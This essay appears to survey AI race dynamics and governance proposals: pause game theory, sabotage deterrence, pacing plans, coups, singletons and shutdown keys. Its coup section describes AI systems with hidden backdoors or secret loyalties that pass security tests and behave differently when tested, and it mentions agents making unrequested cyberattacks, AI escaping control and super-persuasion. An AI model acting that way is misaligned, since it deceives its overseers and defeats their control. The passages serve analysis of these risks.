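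A state's payoff is 1 for a safe win and 1 − *W* for a safe loss, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. If either state loses control of its AI, both lose *C*. The variable *σ* measures uncertainty. When it is small, a slight edge in speed or ability nearly determines who wins.

Let *r* be the risk from racing, here 0.15, and suppose the two states are equally capable. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too when *C* is greater than *W*(1 − e^(−r/σ))/(2*r*) − 1. If its rival races, the state still does better to pause when *C* is greater than (1 − *r*)*W*(e^(r/σ) − 1)/(2*r*) − 1.

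Suppose that the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and that *σ* is 0.1. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins 82% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). If losing control is exactly as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1), racing is worth 0.57, which is better than pausing. If losing control is three times as bad, racing is worth only 0.33, so a self-interested state would pause. The two choices are worth the same when *C* = 1.59.

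Even at *C* = 3, neither state would want to pause alone. Against a rival that races, pausing is worth about −0.19 and racing about −0.03, because the rival would probably beat a pausing state and might then lose control anyway. A state would pause whatever its rival did only if *C* were above 8.86. The table shows how these two thresholds change when there is less to win or when the outcome is less predictable.

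| Two equal rivals | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 1.59 | *C* above 8.86 |
| Smaller advantage (*W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1) | *C* above 0.81 | *C* above 5.91 |
| Less predictable race (*W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2) | *C* above 0.76 | *C* above 2.16 |

Between the two thresholds, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each needs to know that the other will stop. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Trust". Inspections and diplomacy matter most in this range. Below the lower threshold, a state would break an agreement to pause even if it were sure that its rival was keeping it.

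A large lead can make a moratorium harder to reach. Suppose *C* is 2 and one state would have an 88% chance of winning if both paused. The leader would pause, but the follower would race, because racing would raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The model also shows how one state's false belief can start a race. Suppose that *C* is 1 and the winner's advantage is only 0.3. Two states that knew this could both pause, and neither would gain by cheating. But a state that wrongly believed the winner would take everything would race whatever its rival did. Its better-informed rival would then do better to race too.

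These results apply less directly to a real moratorium than they seem to, because in the equations one state always builds superintelligence, even if both pause. "Pausing" therefore means developing it slowly and with perfect safety. If both states stopped completely, a state that cheated would be certain to win. If each state also valued the status quo at 0.5, *C* would have to exceed 2.33 for a joint halt to hold in the winner-take-all case. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a real race would unfold over time, might involve more than two states and might continue after the first superintelligence.

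They also argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, which would make a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and a later poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe. But governments do not always act on voters' fears. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that legislation has largely stalled.

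### Trying to win

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead. He thought a healthy lead would let the country "cash in" some of the extra time to make superintelligence safe. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he also wanted the United States to offer China a deal once an American victory was clear. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of AI. In return, it would get a share of the peaceful benefits and an American promise not to interfere in its affairs.

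Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar strategy for a coalition of democracies in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He hoped they could turn superior AI into a lasting advantage, perhaps an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Anthropic has since repeated that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, recounts how American policy also came to combine help for companies pursuing AGI with efforts to slow China, which began with sweeping export controls in October 2022.

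This strategy is attractive because it might keep an authoritarian government from gaining a decisive advantage, and because a country that is ahead has something to bargain with. According to Axios' *AI+ Government*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up an AI safety protocol, which he said was possible only because the United States was in the lead.

The size of that lead is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan. The same newsletter cites a Commerce Department analysis that put a leading Chinese model only about eight months behind the best American ones. If making superintelligence safe took several years, an eight-month lead would not be long enough.

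The plan also depends on China not starting a preventive war as the United States approaches superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner seems to assume it would not. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its terms, or disarm it without unacceptable losses. It would also have to care enough about safety to use its lead to make AI safer, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

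In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) list seven things an American national project would have to do: stay ahead, keep its AI from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid building misaligned AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage, and prevent a power grab at home. If each had an independent 80% chance of success, the project would have about a 21% chance. The real chances are unknown and probably not independent, but the plan fails if any step fails badly.

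Supporters can reply that restraint would be worse if China raced anyway. As one piece of evidence, Roussel and colleagues mention that in 2025 the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. But a company's ambition does not prove that a national program exists, and several American companies have announced the same goal.

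### Threatening sabotage

AI safety researcher Hendrycks, former Google head Schmidt, and Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, expect rival states to prevent anyone from winning the race. If one state came close to a monopoly on superintelligence, others would feel threatened whether or not it kept control of the AI, so they would sabotage the project. The three call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

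A rival could start by spying on the project and then secretly damage it, for example by corrupting its training data or blackmailing an employee. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling or power systems of data centers. After that, it could bomb the data centers or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a bombing would probably be unnecessary.

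They argue that a project could not easily protect itself. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, and an underground one might take three to five times as long to build. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, but that states must work to keep it stable. In their view, states should agree on what each level of escalation means, build large data centers far from cities and avoid fortifying them. Inspections could help distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. To protect secrets, an AI inspector might examine a rival's code and report only whether it complied.

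The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a nuclear state can wait to be attacked and then retaliate, whereas under MAIM a state would have to attack first, relying on intelligence about a project that might be harmless. It would also be hard to say when a project had gone too far. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes the use of AI to improve AI as a broad spectrum, from models writing routine code, as they have for years, to models building their own successors without human help. States could not believably threaten every project on this spectrum, and if they threatened only the most extreme ones, they might act too late.

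Barnett and Scher question whether the standoff could last. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage them. Training today's best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, which helps spies find the projects, but this could change. Rendall and colleagues add that cyberattacks might not work. Their doubts about attacking a nuclear power also apply here.

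Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by proposing inspections and clear rules of escalation. Rivals that could agree on those might also agree directly on limits. But the threat of sabotage would give them a reason to keep such an agreement, and Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break any treaty that isn't backed by a threat of force. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a short version of the proposal, proposes that the United States announce that it will retaliate against any rival project aimed at superintelligence. It acknowledges that Chinese and Russian leaders would retaliate against an American project in the same way.

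### Slowing down together

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, Amodei (2026) proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its promises. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Under the plan, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try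 to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

His November essay outlines a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, even if the company planned to use it only internally. Companies would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

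Amodei still rejects a complete pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep export controls on China. His plan would therefore use some, but not all, of the lead that his 2024 strategy aimed to build.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long the plan would delay AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic has also postponed the initial training of its next model by six weeks, but the estimated delay to dangerous capabilities is only two to three days because other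 research continues.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays are this short because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If each day of waiting still added about two days of delay over longer waits, a company would have to wait almost six months to gain one year. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that Amodei's 60 to 90 days would fall well short of the year or two he hopes for.

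Some critics want to go much further. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the race to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than slow down. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's staying near the front sets an example for other companies and encourages them to race.

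Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so it would probably require an agreement with China. He recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying hard to negotiate. If China is determined to race anyway, he thinks the United States should resume research, but as slowly as it can without losing. His proposal goes further than Amodei's plan, but it includes a fallback in case China refuses, unlike the agreement to postpone superintelligence that Scher and colleagues propose.

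Opponents of any American slowdown fear that China would catch up. If China kept its current pace, a four-month delay would use up about half of an eight-month lead. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that China would slow down too, because its companies would have less capable American models to copy and worse algorithms to steal. This argument is stronger the more China's progress depends on American work, and it would not hold for long if Chinese companies automated their own research.

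The US and Chinese governments have begun to cooperate on a small scale. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help contain an accident but would not limit how fast either country can develop AI.

In the United States, competition law complicates a joint slowdown. It generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and an agreement to delay new models could look like such a restriction, even if the companies' motive was safety. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

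Even a weak antitrust lawsuit could discourage companies from discussing safety. But an exemption might also protect companies that used safety as an excuse to limit competition. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid much of the problem, since they wouldn't need to agree among themselves.

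### Who would control the winning AI?

A country that won the race would still have to decide who inside it controlled the AI. Amadori and colleagues warn in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* that superintelligence could make "snap coups" possible, because whoever controlled it could override any political or military authority. That person might be a president or a company's chief executive, but might also be an engineer or a hacker who had inserted a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of the system.

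Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state might replace soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part, with AI systems loyal only to him. The leaders of an AI project might build secret loyalties into systems they sell to the army. Military robots with such loyalties could pass every security test and later seize the capital on the developer's orders. A small group might also keep the best AI for itself and use the AI's skill in strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design to gain power until the group could take over.

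Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects forbid their systems to help with a coup, audit them for secret loyalties and share the most capable ones with several independent groups. They also recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, watch the leading projects closely and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. For example, if three companies each supplied a third of an army's robots, a plotter who had corrupted one company would face twice as many robots as he controlled.

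An audit may miss a secret loyalty if a skilled team has hidden it, especially if the AI behaves differently in tests. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could help find one, since they would see how a company trained its AI as well as how the finished system behaved. Rules against coups are hardest to apply when people disagree about who the lawful government is, which is common during a coup.

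The danger of a coup also affects whether a country should have one national AI project or several. A single project could protect its secrets and apply the same safety rules everywhere, and it would end the race between domestic companies. But it would put the best AI under one chain of command, so a plotter would need to capture only one organization. It might also alarm other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites could easily spot an American superintelligence project in the desert, and that China would see it as a bid for world domination.

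In Barnett and Scher's judgment, an American national project would carry a low risk of misuse by terrorists and other malicious groups, but a high risk of war and of locking in a bad regime. They rate continued private development as having a high risk of misuse and a medium risk of war and bad lock-in. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases, and would prefer a worldwide halt over either option.

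If a single project would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI, the best argument for one is that it would keep dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists. Strict security rules for several companies could achieve some of the same benefit without giving one group all the control. But several projects would protect against a coup only if they were independent. For example, three suppliers that built on the same underlying model could all inherit the same backdoor.

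## Who could legitimately hold power over the whole world, and under what limits?

After a coup in one country, opponents can flee abroad, and the new regime still has to deal with foreign powers. Under a singleton, there would be no independent foreign powers and nowhere to flee, so people would depend entirely on the safeguards within it.

### Bostrom's arguments for and against

Bostrom lists four problems that a good singleton could solve but many independent powers might not. It could end arms races, which are expensive even if they never lead to war. It could prevent a race to settle space. In a model by Robin Hanson, competing settlers would burn up resources that everyone might have shared. It could stop a small group from using a decisive advantage to harm everyone else or take far more than its share. And it could counter evolutionary pressures, such as those that would drive out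 Bostrom's "hobbyists", by changing which kinds of minds do well.

Bostrom's main argument against a singleton is that if it went bad, all of civilization would go bad with it. A badly governed state today faces several pressures to improve. Its rivals may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to better-run countries. East Germans, for example, could watch West German television, and in 1989 tens of thousands left through Hungary and Czechoslovakia. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Bostrom suggests that a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies under its rule, but they would survive only as long as it let them.

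Creating a singleton could also be dangerous, especially if one nation tried to force it on others strong enough to fight back. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent one could sometimes be dangerous too, and that some singletons would waste a lot on extra bureaucracy.

People might never be able to undo a bad singleton, which is some reason to wait before forming one. But waiting is also risky if an arms race could destroy civilization in the meantime.

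### Which benefits need a singleton?

Most of the benefits Bostrom lists require less than control over the whole world's taxes and territory.

States have often limited particular weapons by treaty without giving up their independence. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would put inspectors in data centers but leave matters such as taxation to each state. Forethought suggests restricting only the most dangerous AI abilities, above all the ability to do AI research, while promoting helpful ones such as forecasting, if this is technically possible. A singleton would also have the power to compel a state that refuses to sign or that cheats. That power matters most if a single violation could cause irreparable harm.

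Sharing wealth would also require much less than a world government. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine an economy so large that 5% of its output would give everyone on Earth $40,000 a year. The world economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. The harder problem is binding the winner of an AI race to a promise to share. Other countries would need to secure some means of enforcing that promise before the winner gained a decisive advantage.

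An agreement on space would only have to cover who may launch settlers and what they may claim. But it would have to be very strict, since nobody could recall a spacecraft that had left at close to the speed of light.

The best argument for a full singleton is evolutionary pressure. If one of ten powers abolished the tax that protected its hobbyists and grew one percentage point a year faster as a result, its size relative to the others would grow about 145-fold in 500 years. An agreement to prevent this would have to govern taxes and the creation of new minds, and bind every power for as long as they competed, so it might itself be a singleton.

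### Dividing power

An old way to limit a powerful government is to divide its power. *The Enlightened Absolutists*, an online essay about constitutions for AGI, argues that constitutions work by deterring abuses of power. It cites the Greek scholar Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable largely because the consuls, the senate and the popular assemblies could check one another.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney applied this tradition to relations among states in *Bounding Power*, which Inoguchi (2008) calls a masterly contribution to the revival of classical political theory. Deudney argues that people are unsafe both under anarchy, where nothing restrains other states, and under hierarchy, where nothing restrains the ruler. A republic tries to restrain both. In a 2024 article, *Bounding Superpowers*, Deudney and Devanshu Singh applied republican constitutionalism to the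 problem of controlling superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that an AI that escaped control could itself become the unrestrained ruler.

Republican limits on a singleton would mean that no single office controlled the best AI, the armed forces, the courts and the treasury together. A singleton with divided powers could still meet Bostrom's definition, just as a court can overrule a president without threatening the supremacy of the republic they both belong to.

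The philosopher Philip Pettit sets a more demanding standard. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that for Pettit, people are unfree if anyone has uncontrolled power to interfere in their lives, even if that power is never used. A slave is therefore unfree even under a kind master. By this standard, a superintelligence that governed well for a thousand years would still dominate people if they had no effective way to challenge its decisions.

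### Two plans for sharing control of AGI

Two recent proposals concern who would control the first AGI. Neither would immediately create a singleton, but the project set up under either one might become the de facto world government that Forethought describes. The project's board would by default have the final say over what its AI systems did, so the rules for choosing the board might become a constitution for the world.

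*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes leaving AGI development to one or more corporations whose shares people and governments around the world could buy. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate safety but promise not to nationalize the companies. Foreign investors would profit if the project succeeded, which might give their countries less reason to race against it or sabotage it. Bostrom describes the plan as close to the status quo and does not claim great confidence in it.

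Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a treaty organization modeled on Intelsat, a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network. The new organization's nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire companies to build AGI and would ban the largest training runs outside the project. William MacAskill, who wrote the proposal, expects many of its details to be wrong.

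| | Open global investment | "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Shareholders, within safety rules set by the host government | Member countries: the United States has 52% of the shares and the other eight founders have 15% in total |
| Main limits | The host government may not nationalize the company or impose confiscatory taxes | The AI may not be loyal to one person or country, and members may not use it to violate the sovereignty of cooperating countries |
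| Who can stop it | The host government, and perhaps a group of countries with shutdown keys | Leaders of the founding countries, who have access to kill switches in the data centers |
| Cost of leaving | Investors can sell their shares | Countries that train frontier AI without permission lose all AI-related trade with members |
| End date | None, but Bostrom intends the plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence | Five years after AGI or 2045, whichever comes first |

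### Who would have to consent?

Everyone would bear the risks of superintelligence, including people who had never heard of it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan, who they think should receive a share of the benefits in return. But even a government that compensated her well would still be ruling her without her consent or her parents' consent.

Bostrom argues that open investment would be more inclusive than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8% of people who live elsewhere. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. The coefficient would be about 0.96 if all Americans had equal stakes in the project and nobody else had any. He puts the coefficient for worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

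Both figures show extreme inequality, and the second is a better measure of wealth than of control, because shares can carry different numbers of votes. In Bostrom's illustration, if 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes. Bostrom would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but a company's founders might not agree.

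The founding countries in Forethought's proposal contain only about 9% of the world's population. Forethought defends a coalition of democracies partly on the grounds that the United States would be unlikely to accept a global democracy. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from avoiding a dictatorship. Going from one ruler to a system that represents 100 million people multiplies the number represented by 100 million, while going from a large coalition to all of humanity multiplies it by only about ten.

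This is a reasonable argument about the range of moral views that would shape the future, but a poor one about the right to rule, because a Nigerian has as much claim to a say as an American, however many people already have a say. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join the project, the figure was 31%. These results are a reason to worry about how a world electorate might vote, but many constitutions protect basic rights from majorities without taking away anyone's vote.

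The voting rules would also give the United States more power than they appear to. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Companies could buy some of the shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23% that Forethought sets aside for new members, and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds. It could then pass a major decision with the agreement of only five other founders.

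AI could also make consent less meaningful. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. If such a system existed, even a unanimous vote for a world government would be weak evidence of real consent. They suggest that consent might count only if each person had a capable AI adviser, but that would not help if the government seeking their votes had trained the advisers. A referendum would mean more if it took place before anyone had a super-persuader and while a no vote could still stop the plan.

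### Could people keep the authority within its limits?

Subsidiarity, a common principle for limiting a central authority, assigns decisions to the lowest level that can make them effectively. Rost points out that this gives little protection against a superintelligence. If the AI were better than every government at every task, there would always be an argument for giving it another task. A fixed list of powers would be safer than a test of competence, because people could then refuse to transfer a task even if the AI would do it better.

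Someone other than the central authority would also have to interpret the list. In the European Union, national parliaments can object that a proposed law belongs at the national level. If their objections carry at least a third of the allotted votes, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may then keep it. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a regulation on the right to take collective action. The Commission did not accept their objections, but it withdrew the proposal because member governments did not support it. If they had, the Commission could have gone ahead.

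Both AGI plans therefore include physical means of stopping the project. In one version of Bostrom's, each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centers, which would shut down if they received too few. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the AI would stop only if six or more countries withheld theirs. Forethought would also encrypt the model's weights, if possible, and divide them among the founders, so that using them would require the consent of six.

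These measures would protect against a host country that tried to seize the project early. They would be less useful once the AI had designed weapons or trained successors that ran elsewhere. The countries with keys might also hesitate to use them if their hospitals and power grids had come to depend on the AI.

The people who hold checks on power would also have to recognize when to use them. Rost thinks most checks depend on a rough equality of understanding between the rulers and the ruled. Legislators can't set interest rates as well as central bankers, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them. A central bank can be secretive and still answer to a legislature that understands its work. If no legislator could tell whether a superintelligence was governing well, the checks that depend on that understanding would all fail together.

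Better tools for reading an AI's reasoning might help, but Rost distinguishes hidden reasoning from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime, even though its maker kept its workings secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits. Disclosure could have solved the secrecy problem because COMPAS is a simple statistical model, but it might not be enough for a superintelligence.

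People could still judge a superintelligence by its record, as patients judge a doctor whose science they don't understand. Rost considers this the most promising basis for its authority. But a superintelligence could influence the statistics people used to judge it, and nobody would know how well the world might have done without it.

### Could anyone leave?

A right to secede would be hard to reconcile with a singleton, because a region that left could build its own army. A singleton could more easily let individuals move between regions, as citizens of a federation can. If its regions had different laws and competed for residents, people could escape bad local government, but they would still have no way to leave a bad central government.

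Under Forethought's plan, a country could stay outside the project and still receive some of its profits, buy access to some of its AI and get assurances that members would respect its sovereignty. But it would have to give up training its own frontier models. The penalty for refusing is severe because the plan is meant to stop a race. So the right to leave might be of very little use to a country whose economy already depended on the project's AI.

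Emigration might also restrain a future government less than it has in the past. People who leave a badly run country take their skills and taxes with them, so its rulers have a reason to treat them better. If AI did nearly all the work, rulers would lose little by letting everyone leave. Emigration would then protect the people who left but give the government little reason to improve. It would also be possible only if there were somewhere to go that the singleton did not control.

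### What should later generations be able to change?

Forethought wants its project to be temporary because people will understand the problem better once they have AGI to help them. Intelsat also began with an interim agreement, and control gradually shifted from the United States to other members. But the United States could not have used satellites to rule the other members. If it controlled a superintelligence by the time the AGI treaty expired, the others might have nothing to bargain with. An end date would protect them more if the treaty also specified what would happen without a new agreement. For example, it could require the AI to stop running until members reached one.

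Ordinary elections might not work either. Digital minds could copy themselves, and if each copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most copies would win. Bostrom and colleagues see three options: deny some people an equal vote, restrict the creation of new people who would qualify for one, or let the rich buy influence by creating voters. Under one version of the first option, parents would split their voting power with their descendants. If a mind made 999 copies of itself, it and each copy would have a thousandth of a vote. Members of a large human family would each lose influence in the same way.

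Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes, so that none could gain power by increasing its population. It acknowledges that the shares could become very unfair over time. A country that starts with 5% of the population and 5% of the votes might still have 5% of the votes after growing to 50% of the population.

Bostrom and colleagues also want institutions that can act quickly and adapt their rules as AI changes the world. But a constitution protects people partly because it is hard to change. One compromise would be to make it easy to reduce the authority's powers and hard to increase them. For instance, a third of the member countries could withdraw a power, while granting one would require nine-tenths. A small minority could still weaken the authority in an emergency.

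### Would any safeguard survive?

Some critics think all such designs are futile, because whoever controls a superintelligence could ignore them. A court could order the head of a government project to hand over the AI, but the order would have little effect if the AI could defeat anyone who tried to enforce it.

This objection is strong against safeguards that people try to add after one person controls the AI, but weaker against measures that prevent anyone from gaining sole control, such as dividing the weights among several countries. Developers could also train the AI to refuse unlawful orders, including orders to disable its own safeguards. But people would then depend on the AI's goals, since they could no longer overrule it by force.

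Rost reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion from more favorable assumptions. Rost imagines a superintelligence that tries to do its job and has authority over only one area, such as checking that states obey a treaty. Human institutions could override it, and its mandate would expire unless they renewed it. National governments would keep most of their powers, so it would not be a singleton. Rost still finds structural failures on four of six tests. Better institutions might fix two of them by keeping the AI within its area and making sure society could carry on if the AI failed. The other two are that people couldn't assess the AI's reasons and couldn't effectively contest its power, and Rost thinks these call for new political theory.

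Rost mainly considers a single AI but allows that several superintelligences with different goals might check one another, which would help only if they didn't cooperate against people. The analysis also applies less directly to a world republic run by people, because citizens could understand its leaders, though perhaps not the advice those leaders received from AI.

### Is lasting anarchy worse?

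Some writers think the greater danger is that states will remain independent. Studebaker argues in *Why Federalism* that countries need a supranational federal republic to avoid war and sustain trade. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war for more than 40 years without such a republic, but that doesn't show that states could avoid war indefinitely.

Forming a singleton would be closer to taking one large risk, while anarchy would expose the world to a smaller risk every year. Suppose that forming a singleton carried a 30% chance of permanent tyranny, that anarchy carried a 1% chance each year of an equally bad catastrophe, and that a good singleton would remove that annual risk. After 36 years, the cumulative risk under anarchy would exceed 30%, making it the more dangerous choice. If treaties reduced the annual risk to 0.1%, reaching that point would take more than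 350 years. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but the example shows that the case for a singleton depends heavily on how far treaties and other limited agreements can reduce the risk.

Bostrom and colleagues want someone to be able to stabilize the world by drastic means, possibly including a singleton, if a failure of coordination would otherwise be catastrophic. Keeping this ability in reserve would avoid creating a world government that might prove unnecessary. But an actor that could form a singleton in an emergency would already be close to having a decisive strategic advantage, and it might be tempted to invent an emergency.

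The Roman Republic had a partial answer to this problem. The Senate decided when an emergency called for a dictator, who could serve for no more than six months and had to preserve the existing constitution. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in 16 days and immediately resigned. A treaty could likewise let one group of countries declare an emergency and another act on it, with a fixed end date. But Rost notes that Roman dictators also had reputations to protect and faced political consequences if they stayed on, so such a treaty would work only while the other countries could still force the group with emergency powers to give them up.

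## When do measures against one danger increase another?

Measures against one danger can increase another because prepotent AI, a decisive strategic advantage and a bad singleton call for different remedies. For example, emergency powers that let a group of countries avert a catastrophe could also help that group take over the world. To prevent prepotent AI, governments would have to control everyone who might deploy it, but to prevent a decisive strategic advantage, they would have to keep any one body from gaining too much power, including the one exercising that control. People who feared a bad singleton would want several powers strong enough to resist a world authority, but each of those powers could build dangerous AI.

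### Would worldwide control lead to a singleton?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and gray ones, which are harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. In Bostrom's main example, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city regardless of the consequences, about 8,000 people worldwide would want to.

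The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, and people have very different motives. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

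AI could make the world vulnerable in several ways. If prepotent AI became easy to build, it would resemble Bostrom's example of a homemade bomb. Bostrom also mentions a race for superintelligence, in which a leading developer might have to launch its AI before making it safe or lose its lead to a more reckless competitor. Critch's production web is closer to Bostrom's example of a much worse version of global warming, in which millions of people each profit from doing a little damage.

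Bostrom doubts that changing people's motives would help much against an easily made weapon. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization might cut the risk by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many of them it would take. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, each equally likely, then halving the number of such people covers only 0.3 of one order of magnitude, or 5% to 10% of the range.

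A general solution would therefore need much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Some authority would also have to compel every state to take part, since one state that refused could shelter someone able to kill billions.

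Bostrom writes that, for the purposes of the hypothesis, that authority could be either a world government or a superpower strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Such a superpower would have a decisive strategic advantage, or something very close to one. An effort to prevent unstoppable AI could therefore increase either of the other two dangers.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a clear threat before building the panopticon, though he does not conclude that anyone should build it. The warning might come only hours or days ahead, while the system would take years to build. Governments could build it early and leave it mostly unused, but having it in place would make it easier for a later government to become totalitarian. Requiring several independent parties to approve each use would reduce that danger.

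The online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would itself be a catastrophic risk. States have carried out many of the worst massacres in history. The Khmer Rouge, for example, killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. A world state would also want dangerous technology to keep itself in power. One of the essay's examples is the AI in Bostrom's panopticon, which would watch everyone and could send armed police after them. Such an AI would already have much of what it needed to become prepotent.

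The essay favors speeding up technology instead, so that people find antidotes sooner. Suppose an urn of ten balls contains one black ball and one antidote to it. If people draw one ball at a time, the chance that the black ball comes out before the antidote is 50%. Drawing two at once lowers that chance to 44%, because both may come out together, and drawing five at once lowers it to 28%.

This works only if every danger has an antidote that people can use immediately. The essay argues that this is likely because technology is versatile. That may be true for many diseases, but a prepotent AI would leave no time to develop a defense after it was deployed. Developing technology faster also leaves less time for testing, and an AI system, unlike a ball in the urn, can be tested before its release.

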